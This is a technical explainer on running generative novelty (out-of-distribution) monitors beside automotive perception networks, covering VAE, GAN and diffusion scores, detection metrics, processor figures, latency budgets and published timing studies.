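# Running generative novelty monitors in real time on vehicle processors

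## What a novelty monitor computes and what it runs on

A novelty monitor is a program that runs beside a vehicle's driving software and scores how much each input differs from the training data. Inputs unlike the training data are usually called out-of-distribution (OOD), and ordinary inputs are called in-distribution. A generative novelty monitor uses a model that has learned to reproduce ordinary driving images, and the score rises as the model's fit to a camera frame gets worse. The monitor screens inputs to the perception stack, the networks that turn camera and other sensor data into objects, lanes and free space. The monitor usually has to share a processor with these networks.

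Perception networks need a separate novelty monitor because they don't reliably signal when an object is unfamiliar. A segmentation network assigns each pixel a class from a fixed list. Cityscapes, a widely used dataset of street scenes, has 19 evaluation classes, so a network trained on them has to label a tree stump in the road as one of those 19. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis et al., 2021), a benchmark for finding unknown objects in road scenes, notes that such networks tend to be overconfident even on objects outside their classes, so engineers can't rely on a drop in confidence to detect them.

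Bad weather can cause the same trouble across a whole image. *Design Methodology for Deep Out-of-Distribution Detectors in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems* (Yuhas, Ng and Easwaran, 2022) gives the example of an object detector trained without extreme rain, which is unlikely to find obstacles accurately when it runs in such rain. After an alarm, the vehicle can slow down, plan another route, alert the driver, hand back control or enter a safe state, such as a stop at the roadside. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) describes a driverless taxi with no human to take over, so that vehicle cannot hand back control.

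Unfamiliar inputs are not necessarily dangerous. Feng, Ng and Easwaran (2021), in *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications*, observe that a designer may not want a change from town to countryside to count as novel, and the definition that Chan and colleagues use excludes a car in a new colour. Whoever chooses the training data has to decide such cases, because a monitor that brakes for every harmless but unfamiliar scene is useless, however fast it runs.

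### Three families of generative model

A variational autoencoder (VAE) takes in an image and gives out a short code and a rebuilt image. Its encoder compresses the image into a mean and a variance for each number in the code, and its decoder rebuilds the image from a code drawn from that distribution. In the VAE that Yuhas and colleagues started from, a 224×224 colour image (150,528 numbers) shrinks to a code of 36. Training maximises the evidence lower bound, a quantity that never exceeds the log-probability of the image under the model:

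$$\text{ELBO}(x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid x)}\big[\ln p(x \mid z)\big]}_{\text{reconstruction term}} \;-\; \beta\,\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\big\|\,p(z)\big)}_{\text{KL term}}$$

Here $x$ is the image, $z$ the code, $q(z \mid x)$ the encoder's distribution over codes and $p(z)$ a simple fixed distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. For a decoder with Gaussian pixel noise of fixed size, it equals the negative squared difference between the image and its reconstruction, up to a scale and a constant. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, penalises differences between $q(z \mid x)$ and $p(z)$. For Gaussian codes with means $\mu_i$ and variances $\sigma_i^2$, it equals $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i(\mu_i^2+\sigma_i^2-1-\ln\sigma_i^2)$, which is zero only when every mean is 0 and every variance is 1. The weight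 $\beta$ is 1 in the original version. Tuning it can make separate numbers in the code respond to separate factors such as rain or brightness, and Yuhas and colleagues chose 2.32.

Each term can serve as a novelty score once training is over. A reconstruction score compares the image with its rebuilt version and needs both halves of the network. A latent score, such as the KL term, needs only the encoder. Reconstruction scores have a known weakness. Feng and colleagues describe a VAE trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of common objects, that fails to flag most images of digits from another set, SVHN, because their likelihoods overlap with those of the training images. Even when a model trained on one data set fails to detect images from a second, a model trained on the second may accurately detect images from the first. Feng and colleagues cite earlier experiments that attribute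 the failure to image complexity, since plain images are easy to model whatever they show. This matters on the road because fog and darkness also remove detail.

GAN resynthesis turns a camera frame into a map of mismatches. A segmentation network first converts the frame into a class map. A generative adversarial network (GAN), whose image generator was trained against a second network that separates real images from generated ones, then creates a new street scene from the class map alone. According to Chan and colleagues, the intuition behind all such methods is that the new image preserves the look of known objects better than that of unknown ones. If the segmentation network labels a tree stump as road, the generator paints bare road where the stump stood. Subtracting one image from the other is a poor way to find mismatches because a class map does not record details such as the colour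 of a parked car, so some methods add a third network to compare the images.

A diffusion detector mixes a known amount of random noise into an image, or into the features that another network has computed from it: $x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the noise and $a_t$ sets how much of the original remains. A denoising network trained on ordinary driving data then estimates the noise as $\hat\varepsilon$. The score is the error $\|\varepsilon-\hat\varepsilon\|^2$, which tends to be larger for inputs unlike the training data. Other versions remove the noise over many steps and compare the result with the original. Each step requires a full pass through the denoiser, so the amount of computation depends largely on the number of steps.

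### One score per frame or one per pixel

Some monitors reduce a frame to a single number, and others give each pixel its own score. Rain or low sun changes most of the image, so a single number captures it well enough, but it can miss a small object. In RoadObstacle21, one of the two data sets in the benchmark by Chan and colleagues, the average obstacle covers 0.10% of the image. If the reconstruction error on such an obstacle is 20 times its normal value, the average error over the frame rises by only 1.9%, which ordinary variation between frames could easily hide.

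A per-pixel map avoids the dilution and also locates the object, so the vehicle can ignore a strange statue on the pavement and brake for a mattress in its lane. The map has to be as large as the image, or nearly so, which normally means running a decoder or generator. A VAE's latent score gives no map because the code describes the whole frame.

### AUROC, AP and FPR95

Three measures of detection recur in the literature, and a toy test with ten frames is enough to compute all of them. Four of the frames are novel, and the monitor ranks them like this:

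| Score | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | novel | novel | ordinary | novel | ordinary | ordinary | novel | ordinary | ordinary | ordinary |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random novel frame scores higher than a random ordinary one. The four novel and six ordinary frames make 24 pairs, and the novel frame scores higher in 20 of them, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

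Average precision (AP) is the mean of the precision at each novel frame, which is the share of frames from the top of the ranking down to that frame that are novel. Here those shares are 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/7, and their mean is also 0.83. FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of novel items. With only four novel frames, the threshold has to catch them all, so it is set at 4. Three of the six ordinary frames raise false alarms at that threshold, so FPR95 is 50%.

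AUROC and AP agree here only because of the ratio of ordinary to novel frames. Replacing each ordinary frame with ten that have the same score leaves AUROC and FPR95 unchanged but lowers AP to 0.59. Yuhas and colleagues tested on equal numbers of ordinary and novel samples and reported AUROC. An AP is hard to interpret without knowing the data set it came from, because random scoring would give about 0.003 on RoadObstacle21, where only about 0.3% of the labelled pixels belong to obstacles, and about 0.14 on its sister set, RoadAnomaly21.

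All three metrics can also overstate how well a monitor will work on video. At 30 frames per second, an FPR95 of 5% amounts to 5,400 false alarms in an hour of ordinary driving, so designers often pool scores over time. One of Yuhas and colleagues' monitors uses the last 20 scores, which cover one second at its target frame rate.

### The computers behind the published timings

The smallest machines are hobby boards. Yuhas and colleagues used small robot cars carrying either a Jetson Nano or a Raspberry Pi 4 with Google's Edge TPU, an accelerator chip for neural networks. Google Coral's *USB Accelerator datasheet* (2019) rates the chip at 4 trillion operations per second (4 TOPS) for 2 watts. It also recommends an ambient temperature of at most 25 °C at full clock frequency, and the temperature inside a car parked in the sun would soon exceed that. NVIDIA rates the Nano at 472 billion operations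 per second.

Embedded modules are more powerful boards that manufacturers build into robots and other machines. NVIDIA (2022) lists the Jetson AGX Xavier at 10 to 30 watts and its successor, the AGX Orin, at 15 to 60 watts. The newest Jetson module, the T5000, belongs to the Thor generation.

Vehicle computers use chips made for cars. NVIDIA sells its current pair to developers as kits, which its *DRIVE AGX Developer Kits* compares side by side. A timing from one of these kits is not quite equivalent to one from a production car, because NVIDIA (2025) specifies the Thor kit at 350 watts and its bench version for 0 to 35 °C. Among NVIDIA's rivals, Horizon Robotics' *征程*, the product page for its Journey chips, advertises up to 560 TOPS and AEC-Q100 Grade 2 automotive qualification. Rivian has announced a computer of its own design with 1,600 TOPS, and Waymo says its custom chips alone deliver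 more than 1,000 TOPS while its system handles 13 cameras. Qualcomm's *QAM8797P*, the page for the Snapdragon Ride Elite, advertises support for up to 20 high-resolution cameras and a sixfold gain in AI performance, but gives no absolute performance figure.

| Class | Computer | Maker's peak figure | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobby board | Coral USB Accelerator | 4 TOPS, INT8 | 5 Gbit/s USB link to host |
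| Hobby board | Jetson Nano | 0.472 TFLOPS | – |
| Embedded module | Jetson AGX Xavier | 32 TOPS, dense INT8 | – |
| Embedded module | Jetson AGX Orin 64GB | 138 TOPS, dense INT8; 275 sparse | 204.8 GB/s |
| Embedded module | Jetson T5000 (Thor) | 1,035 TFLOPS, dense FP4; 2,070 sparse | 273 GB/s |
| Vehicle computer | DRIVE AGX Orin | 254 TOPS, INT8 | 200 GB/s |
| Vehicle computer | DRIVE AGX Thor | 1,000 TOPS, INT8 | 273 GB/s |
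| Vehicle computer | Horizon Journey 6 | 10–560 TOPS, with half sparsity | – |
| Vehicle computer | Rivian Gen 3 | 1,600 TOPS, sparse INT8 | – |

INT8 means 8-bit integers and FP4 means 4-bit floating-point numbers. TFLOPS are trillions of floating-point operations per second. The bandwidth figures for the two Jetson modules come from NVIDIA's comparison of its developer kits.

Researchers also time detectors on desktop GPUs, which cars don't use. A GeForce RTX 4090, for example, reads memory at about 1,000 GB/s, several times faster than either DRIVE kit, and can draw 450 watts.

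### Why operations per second do not predict latency

Scaling a timing from one row of the table to another by the ratio of the peak figures is unreliable for several reasons, the first being how makers count operations. "Sparse" figures assume that half the weights in a network are zero, so that the chip can skip them. NVIDIA advertises 2,070 trillion operations per second for the Jetson T5000 with sparse 4-bit arithmetic, but the figure falls to 1,035 without sparsity and 517 with dense 8-bit floating point. The gap is wider still for a network left in 32-bit floating point, the format in which Yuhas and colleagues trained theirs. The DRIVE AGX Orin peaks at 5.2 trillion operations per second in that format, compared with 254 trillion at INT8. Of those 254 trillion, 87 trillion come from a separate accelerator that a network compiled only for the GPU does not use.

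Quantization, which means storing and computing a network's numbers with fewer bits, makes the larger figures possible, but it does not always make a monitor faster. On the Jetson Nano's GPU, Yuhas and colleagues found that their VAE monitor ran slower with 16-bit arithmetic than with 32-bit in two of the three software arrangements they tried, probably because converting the numbers took time.

Then there is memory. A layer can finish no sooner than its arithmetic allows, and no sooner than its data can arrive:

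$$\text{time} \ge \max\left(\frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak rate}},\ \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{memory bandwidth}}\right)$$

One layer in the encoder of that same monitor turns 2,048 numbers into 1,000, which takes about 2 million weights. For a single image, each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. At 8 bits per weight, the DRIVE AGX Thor would need about 0.004 microseconds for the arithmetic and 7.5 microseconds to fetch the weights from main memory. The fetch takes about 10 microseconds on the Orin. Thor can do four times as much arithmetic per second as Orin but has only a third more memory bandwidth, so this layer would run only about a third faster. Convolutional layers are less limited by bandwidth because they apply each weight at many positions in the image. Data centres can process many images for each fetch, but a car mostly can't, because it needs a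 verdict on the latest frame. Waymo says it often runs small batches and optimises for the performance it achieves at those sizes.

The effect can be large on the Edge TPU. In Google Coral's *Edge TPU performance benchmarks*, the USB version takes 2.6 ms to run MobileNet v2, a compact image classifier, and 296 ms to run VGG16, an older and much larger one. VGG16 needs roughly 31 billion operations, which would take 8 ms at 4 TOPS. But its roughly 138 million weights are far too many to fit in about 8 MB of on-chip memory, and sending them over a 5 Gbit/s USB link takes at least 220 ms. This transfer probably accounts for most of the delay. A working monitor would also need time to shrink each image to the network's input size, which the benchmark leaves out.

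Finally, a chip may lack an operation that the network uses. Google Coral's *TensorFlow models on the Edge TPU* explains that the compiler splits a network at the first unsupported operation and leaves that operation and everything after it to the host's CPU, even the parts that the accelerator could handle. Running even a small part of the network on the CPU can make the whole network ten times slower. The Edge TPU did not support the leaky ReLU that Yuhas and colleagues used, a simple function between layers that lets some negative values through. They replaced it with the plain ReLU, which never outputs a negative number. Their encoder had been producing the logarithm of each variance, which is usually negative, so they had to retrain it to produce the variance itself.

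## Setting the monitor's deadline and measuring against it

A vehicle keeps moving while its monitor works on a frame. At 100 km/h it covers 28 m if detection takes 1 s and 2.8 m if detection takes 100 ms, as Yuhas and colleagues point out. Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, add this distance to the braking distance:

$$d_{\text{stop}} = \frac{v^2}{2a_{\max}} + vL$$

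Here $v$ is the speed, $a_{\max}$ the hardest braking the car can manage and $L$ the delay between sensing and actuation. Rearranging the formula gives the longest delay that still lets the car stop short of an obstacle at distance $d$:

$$L \le \frac{d}{v} - \frac{v}{2a_{\max}}$$

A car travelling at 100 km/h on a dry road and braking at 8 m/s² needs 48 m to stop once it starts braking. If the obstacle comes into view at 60 m, the delay $L$ can be at most 0.42 s, and at 50 m only 0.06 s. On a wet road, braking at 5 m/s², the car needs 77 m, so no monitor would be fast enough at either distance. The delay covers the whole path from camera to brakes, so only part of it is available to the monitor.

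### Published time limits

*The Architectural Implications of Autonomous Driving* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposes that a self-driving system should process each traffic situation within 100 ms, at least ten times a second. Human drivers take about 600 ms to react to an interruption they expect and 850 ms to one they don't. The fastest possible human action takes 100 to 150 ms, and Lin and colleagues reason that an automated car should be faster than that. The 100 ms has to cover object detection, tracking, localisation and planning together. It is a design convention, not a legal limit. Lin and colleagues describe the actual requirement as largely undefined, and note that their figure agrees with published material from Mobileye and Udacity.

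Weng and Yun tested delays in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a single network that turned camera images into driving commands. With delays of up to 100 ms, the car completed at least 92% of its routes. At 200 ms it completed at most 8% and collided in 83–100% of runs. Each configuration had only 12 runs. From 100 ms upwards, Weng and Yun also lengthened the interval between commands to match the delay, so the results don't separate the effect of late commands from that of infrequent ones. The experiment delayed the steering itself, whereas a late novelty result only delays the fallback, so a monitor may have more time than these results suggest.

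ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, defines a fault-tolerant time interval that can be used to set the monitor's deadline. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, 2024) gives this interval as the minimum time from a fault in an electronic system to a possible hazardous event. According to *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024), the time to detect the fault plus the time to reach a safe state must be less than the interval. In the stopping example, if planning and the build-up of brake pressure take 0.25 s of the 0.42 s, that leaves 0.17 s for detection.

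This interval applies to a novelty monitor only by analogy. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) covers only hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour, and a mattress in front of a working camera is not a malfunction. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without a fault. The end of the interval is also hard to determine. Jones and colleagues report that engineers can record when a fault occurs but must judge subjectively when the hazard begins. They propose calculating a 0–100 hazard score from distances, speeds and road conditions, and ending the interval when the score crosses a threshold. For fog that thickens over a minute, the start of the interval would be just as hard to determine.

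### Dividing the frame period

The frame rate sets another limit, because a monitor that checks every frame has to finish one before the next arrives. The frame period is 33 ms at 30 frames per second and 40 ms at 25. Weng and Yun's simulated cameras ran at 20 frames per second. In *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026) set a target of 25 for their per-pixel anomaly detector, reasoning that it should respond faster than a human driver.

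If the monitor and the perception stack take turns on one processor, the time available for each camera image is

$$b = \frac{T - P}{N}$$

where $T$ is the frame period, $P$ the time the perception stack needs in each period and $N$ the number of cameras. Suppose perception needs 20 ms:

| Frame rate | Frame period | Left for the monitor | Per image, six cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 per second | 33.3 ms | 13.3 ms | 2.2 ms |
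| 25 per second | 40 ms | 20 ms | 3.3 ms |
| 20 per second | 50 ms | 30 ms | 5 ms |
| 10 per second | 100 ms | 80 ms | 13.3 ms |

A hypothetical monitor that takes 12 ms per image fits on one camera at 30 frames per second, with 1.3 ms to spare. On six cameras it needs 72 ms, which is more than two frame periods even without counting perception. Processing the six images as a batch would help only if the batch ran more than five times faster than six separate images. Of the rates in the table, only 10 frames per second leaves enough time for six cameras. The monitor could instead skip frames, but that delays detection in a different way.

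The 20 ms for perception is a low figure, which leaves more time for the monitor. *MLPerf Automotive* (Shojaei, Djurdjevic et al., 2025), an industry benchmark for vehicle computers, gives reference timings on an NVIDIA V100, an older data-centre GPU. BEVFormer-tiny, which locates objects in 3D from six 800×450-pixel images, takes 100 ms, and DeepLabv3+, which segments one 3840×2160 image, takes 1,728 ms. Chip makers are expected to run these networks much faster than the reference code does. Still, an engineer should measure $P$ on the actual vehicle computer and use a slow case instead of the average. The formula also ignores contention, the slowdown when both programs use the GPU at once.

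### Throughput and response time

Throughput is the number of frames a monitor processes per second. Response time is the time from a frame's arrival to the monitor's verdict on it, including preprocessing, waiting and data transfer. The 12 ms monitor has a throughput of 83 frames per second when it runs alone, but its response time in the example above is 32 ms because it first waits 20 ms for perception to finish.

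Pipelining can widen the gap between a monitor's response time and the interval between completed frames. If a monitor has three 30 ms stages, each on its own processor, it completes a frame every 30 ms but takes at least 90 ms to process each one. Yuhas and colleagues split their VAE monitor into stages that ran as separate processes on the hobby boards. Response time increased on all the hardware they tested, and throughput did not improve, possibly because the processes spent time waiting for memory.

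They measured throughput by feeding in frames at increasing rates until a backlog formed. Even a small shortfall in processing speed makes the delay grow. A monitor that needs 40 ms per frame at 30 frames per second falls another 6.7 ms behind with each frame, so after ten seconds its results are 2 s late unless the software discards old frames. Shojaei and colleagues therefore provide two kinds of test. In the single-stream test, the computer receives a new input as soon as it finishes the last, which measures its capacity. In the constant-stream test, inputs arrive at a fixed rate, as they do from a camera.

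The response time for a frame is still shorter than the time it takes to notice a new object. The object may appear just after the camera has captured a frame, and many monitors wait for several suspicious frames before they raise an alarm. If an alarm takes $m$ consecutive frames and each response takes $R$, the longest detection time is

$$t_{\text{detect}} = mT + R$$

With $T$ = 33 ms and $R$ = 32 ms, an alarm after three frames takes up to 132 ms, or 3.7 m at 100 km/h. An alarm after five frames takes up to 199 ms, which exceeds the 170 ms left for detection in the stopping example even though the monitor finished processing every frame on time. *Cloud Is Closer Than It Appears* (2026) argues that a model can keep up with the required rate and still be unsafe if its total delay exceeds the time available to react. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception*, Cheng (2023) measures a monitor's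 delay from the moment a perception error begins, because the vehicle may be too close to brake by the time the alarm comes. Yuhas and colleagues use a one-second window of scores, which may delay an alarm by up to a second.

### Missed deadlines and averages

Suppose one monitor always takes 13 ms per frame. Another takes 11.5 ms on 99 frames out of 100 and 61.5 ms on the last, for a mean of 12 ms. With a budget of 13.3 ms, the first is never late. The second has the lower mean but misses a deadline about every three seconds at 30 frames per second, and its output would be late if a pedestrian stepped out during one of those frames.

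Real processors show this kind of spread. In *FALCON*, Que, Liu and Yao (2026) timed ResNet-50, a common image classifier, over 100,000 frames with the same input each time, so that any variation came from the computer. On a Jetson Orin NX, a smaller relative of the AGX Orin, the slowest frame took between 1.1 and 4.4 times the median, depending on the power mode and the run. On an otherwise idle RTX 4090, a desktop card, it took 2.75 times the median. At those ratios, a monitor with a median of 12 ms could occasionally take 53 ms on the Orin NX and 33 ms on the RTX 4090.

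Que and colleagues also tested a programmable chip, the AMD Kria KR260, whose accelerator does a fixed amount of work per frame. A workload with a median time of 95.5 ms missed a 100 ms deadline on 0.027% to 0.152% of frames. At ten frames per second, that is 10 to 55 late frames an hour, and a short test can include none of them. At 30 frames per second, 100,000 frames cover 56 minutes of driving, while the 2,000 iterations that de Martino and colleagues averaged cover 67 seconds.

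Benchmarks of driving computers report high percentiles of latency. Shojaei and colleagues use the 99.9th percentile for driving tasks, which one frame in a thousand exceeds, or one every 33 seconds at 30 frames per second. They chose it partly because a valid test then takes about a day rather than weeks. Lin and colleagues recommend the 99.99th percentile or the worst case. At the same frame rate, the 99.99th percentile still allows a late frame every five and a half minutes.

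Execution time in driving software also depends strongly on the number of objects and the complexity of the scene, according to *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026). An ordinary VAE does the same arithmetic on every image, so a busy street shouldn't slow it down directly, but the street may slow the perception stack. *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (2023), which treats missed deadlines as part of the risk of failure, gives the example of an object detector whose last step takes longer when it has found more boxes. If the monitor shares a processor with the perception stack, it would then have the least time in crowded scenes.

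The designer also has to decide what happens when a verdict is late. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes simulated cars that repeat the previous driving command whenever a new one misses its deadline. One driving model, SimLingo, completed every route in a test town without a collision with no deadline, but kept driving and collided under a 500 ms deadline. Another, ORION, took 1,020 ms per step, missed every deadline and never left the starting point.

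A similar choice arises when a monitor's verdict is late. If the monitor repeats its last verdict, the vehicle will treat an object that first appeared in the late frame as ordinary. If it raises an alarm instead, the miss rates on the KR260 would produce up to 55 false alarms an hour. Que and colleagues used a watchdog, a timer that publishes the previous output marked as stale when the new one is late. The planner could then tolerate one stale verdict and slow the vehicle after several. With the watchdog on, every frame had an output within 10.2 ms of the deadline, though a stale output cannot contain an object that has just appeared.

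### Checking a "real-time" claim

"Real-time" has no fixed meaning in papers on anomaly detection, so a reader has to reconstruct the conditions of the test:

1. Which processor ran the monitor, and in which power mode?
2. How large was the input, how many cameras were there, and do the published detection scores come from the same input size?
3. Did the timing include loading, resizing and normalising the image, and moving it to the accelerator?
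4. Did it include post-processing, up to the final score or alarm?
5. Was anything else running on the processor?
6. Is the figure a mean or a high percentile, over how many frames, and what deadline does it have to meet?

Post-processing can take longer than the network. De Martino and colleagues accelerated the detector PixOOD, whose original version computes the final anomaly scores on the CPU. Moving that step to the GPU cut the time per frame on a Jetson AGX Orin from 234.7 to 62.1 ms, so a timer that stopped at the network's output would have missed most of the delay. On the fifth question, Yuhas and colleagues warn that their results assume a Jetson running nothing else.

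Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Objectiveness and Task-awareness Unknown Region for Autonomous Driving*, describe a detector they call SOTA as suitable for real-time use. It passes the anomaly scores of an existing detector, RbA, to the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a large general-purpose segmentation network. Neither SOTA nor PixOOD rebuilds images as a generative monitor does, but the same questions apply to both:

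| Question | SOTA | Accelerated PixOOD |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | "NVIDIA RTX A100" | Jetson AGX Orin, full power |
| Input size for timing | Not given with the timing | 640 pixels on the longer side |
| Loading and preprocessing | Not stated | Loading and normalisation excluded |
| Post-processing | Described as unnecessary | Scoring included |
| Other programs running | Not stated | Not stated |
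| Time per image | 267–367 ms, mean | 13.3 ms, mean of 2,000 |

The processor is presumably the A100, a data-centre GPU, since NVIDIA's RTX range has no A100. An A100 reads memory more than five times as fast as the DRIVE AGX Thor, so the detector would probably run slower in a car. Even on the A100, at 30 frames per second, the smallest version of SOTA takes eight frame periods per image and the largest takes eleven. A car at 100 km/h travels 7.4 to 10.2 m in that time. Both versions take longer than the 100 ms that Lin and colleagues allow for the whole system, and so does RbA alone, at 183 ms.

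Zheng and colleagues base their claim on the time SAM adds to RbA, which stays below 0.2 s per image, and not on a deadline. The largest version still doubles RbA's running time. Adding SAM raises AP from 91.5% to 96.4% on RoadAnomaly21 but only from 98.24% to 98.26% on RoadObstacle21, the set with small obstacles on the road. Even the smallest version would have to run 20 times faster to fit the 13.3 ms budget in the single-camera example.

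PixOOD comes much closer, taking 13.3 ms of the 20 ms that the example leaves at 25 frames per second, though six cameras would need 80 ms. There is also a gap on the second question on the list. De Martino and colleagues report an AP of 87.5% on LostAndFound, a set of small road obstacles, using images of 2048×1024 pixels. At the 640 pixels they used for the fastest timing, they report detection only for railway scenes, where the same type of model reaches an AP of 39.5%.

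## Choosing a variational autoencoder: full reconstruction or encoder only

An engineer who chooses a VAE still has to decide whether to run its decoder in the car. Leaving the decoder out saves about half the computation, but how much detection worsens varies widely with the kind of novelty and the data set.

### One frame under each score

Both scores begin the same way. In the comparison by Feng and colleagues, the monitor shrinks a camera frame to a 160×120 colour image, or 57,600 numbers. The encoder passes these through four convolutional layers and outputs a mean $\mu_i$ and a variance $\sigma_i^2$ for each number in the code, called a latent variable.

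For a reconstruction score, the monitor next draws a code from these distributions, runs the decoder to get a rebuilt image $\hat{x}$, and averages the squared difference over all $M$ = 57,600 values:

$$s_{\text{rec}}(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}(x_j-\hat{x}_j)^2$$

For a latent score, the monitor skips the decoder and adds up the KL divergence from the prior, a standard Gaussian, over a chosen set $L$ of latent variables:

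$$s_{\text{lat}}(x) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \in L}\left(\mu_i^2+\sigma_i^2-1-\ln\sigma_i^2\right)$$

For example, a latent variable with mean 3 and variance 1 adds 4.5 to this score. Ordinary images also score above zero, because a latent variable can carry information about an image only if its distribution differs from the prior. So the engineer has to set the threshold from the scores of ordinary images held out of training.

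The decoder usually mirrors the encoder and needs about as much arithmetic. Suppose the encoder's four layers have 32, 64, 128 and 256 filters of 5×5 pixels, and each layer halves the width and height. The encoder then needs about 200 million multiplications for a 160×120 image, and the decoder needs another 200 million. Computing the score takes far less arithmetic, with 57,600 squared differences for the reconstruction score or a few hundred operations for a latent score with 30 latent variables.

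Running only the encoder can cut memory use by well over half, because good reconstruction needs more latent variables. Feng and colleagues' reconstruction detector used 1,024 latent variables and 47.2 MB of memory, while their latent detector used 30 latent variables and 14.3 MB.

### Timings with and without the decoder

Feng and colleagues timed three detectors. The reconstruction detector is their version of the design in Cai and Koutsoukos's *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020). The latent detector follows an early form of the method in *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues, 2021).

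The third detector is their own and works on optical flow, an estimate of how far each point in the image has moved between two frames. One encoder takes the horizontal motion and another the vertical, each with 12 latent variables, and the monitor adds their KL terms. It is therefore a latent detector too, with a different input. All the times below are in milliseconds and come from networks in 32-bit floating point:

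| Detector | Workstation: preprocessing | Network | Total | Raspberry Pi 3B+: preprocessing | Network | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.2 | 12.5 | 12.7 | 9.9 | 336.6 | 346.5 |
| Latent | 0.2 | 6.9 | 7.2 | 9.9 | 220.6 | 230.5 |
| Optical flow | 3.7 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 31.7 | 117.7 | 149.4 |

On the workstation, which had a 3.5 GHz Intel Xeon processor, the latent detector's network took 45% less time than the reconstruction detector's. In the single-camera example, where the monitor has 13.3 ms, the reconstruction detector would finish with 0.6 ms to spare and the latent detector with 6.1 ms. With six cameras, the monitor would have 2.2 ms per image, which is too short for either detector.

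The usual optical-flow total of 7.6 ms assumes that the detector reuses earlier flow fields. It needs six fields from seven consecutive frames, and normally it computes only the newest. If the camera drops a frame, the detector may have to recompute all six, which takes 26.3 ms. If the schedule allows only 7.6 ms, the detector would then miss its deadline just after the camera dropped a frame.

The differences between detectors are harder to interpret on the Raspberry Pi. Feng and colleagues removed the pooling layers from the reconstruction network, which made another layer much larger and raised memory use to 101 MB. They also cut the optical-flow input to a single flow field, because the full version took about half a second. With the nuScenes street scenes as training data, the cut lowered F1, which combines precision and recall, from 0.831 to 0.698 for rain added to nuScenes images.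 For rain in the simulated Synthia data set, F1 fell from 0.976 to 0.574. Resizing the image alone took 9.9 ms, three quarters of the 13.3 ms budget.

*Safe Robot Navigation via Multi-Modal Anomaly Detection* (Wellhausen, Ranftl and Hutter, 2020) gives a clearer measure of how much computation a decoder adds, on hardware closer to a car's. For a walking robot, Wellhausen and colleagues built three detectors around the same small encoder and ran them on a Jetson Xavier in its 15-watt mode. Each image had 848×480 pixels, 21 times as many as in the comparison by Feng and colleagues.

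An ordinary autoencoder, which has a decoder but no distribution over codes, took 9.4 ms. A one-class network has only an encoder, trained to map ordinary images close to one fixed point, and an image's score is its distance from that point. This network took 4.6 ms, so removing the decoder cut the time by 51%.

The third detector, which added a normalizing flow, took 42.9 ms. A normalizing flow is an invertible network that turns the encoder's output into a simple distribution so that the monitor can compute an exact likelihood. All three times cover only the network.

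### Decoding more than once

A VAE's encoder outputs a distribution, so a monitor can draw several codes from it and decode each one. Cai and Koutsoukos tried this on a simulated emergency braking system that uses a neural network to estimate the distance to the car ahead from camera images. Their monitor compares the error of each reconstructed image with the errors on 2,040 ordinary calibration images. It treats several unusually large errors as evidence of novelty and accumulates this evidence over successive frames before raising an alarm.

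They tested 108 runs with ordinary weather and 92 in which the simulated rain gradually exceeded anything in the training data. With the settings below, every detector caught all 92 and raised no false alarms. The times are medians on a desktop computer with an RTX 2080 GPU, and the delay runs from the frame at which the rain left the training range:

| Detector | Time per frame | Mean detection delay |
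|---|---|---|
| VAE, 5 samples | 18.7 ms | 19.8 frames |
| VAE, 10 samples | 37.4 ms | 18.7 frames |
| VAE, 20 samples | 75.2 ms | 18.5 frames |
| One-class network, window of 20 frames | 2.2 ms | 13.3 frames |

Cai and Koutsoukos understate how slow the VAE is when they describe these times as similar to those of the networks being monitored and much shorter than the time between frames. The braking system's camera network takes 3.9 ms, so the VAE takes 4.8 times as long with five samples and 19 times as long with 20. With 20 samples, the VAE takes 75.2 ms, which exceeds the 50 ms frame period of the simulation, which ran at 20 frames per second. Going from five samples to 20 quadrupled the computation and raised the alarm only 1.4 frames, or about 70 ms, earlier.

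The VAE's running time rises almost exactly in proportion to the number of samples, at about 3.7 ms each. This suggests that the software ran the encoder again for every sample, although it only needs to run once. Running the encoder once and decoding the samples as a batch might be considerably faster. A single sample, which would take about as long as the braking network, is probably the better starting point for an engineer with a tight deadline.

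The journal version, *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2022), reports somewhat shorter times of 15.5, 31.4 and 64.7 ms. It also adds a test on real driving data from Ford, in which a monitor trained on cloudy freeway scenes had to flag sunny residential streets. With five samples, the monitor made no mistakes in 100 runs, but it took 30 times as long as the network it was checking, which estimates changes in heading in 0.52 ms.

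A learned model is worth this trouble because comparing each frame directly with stored training images is slow. In the same paper, that comparison took about 2.1 s with 8,160 images.

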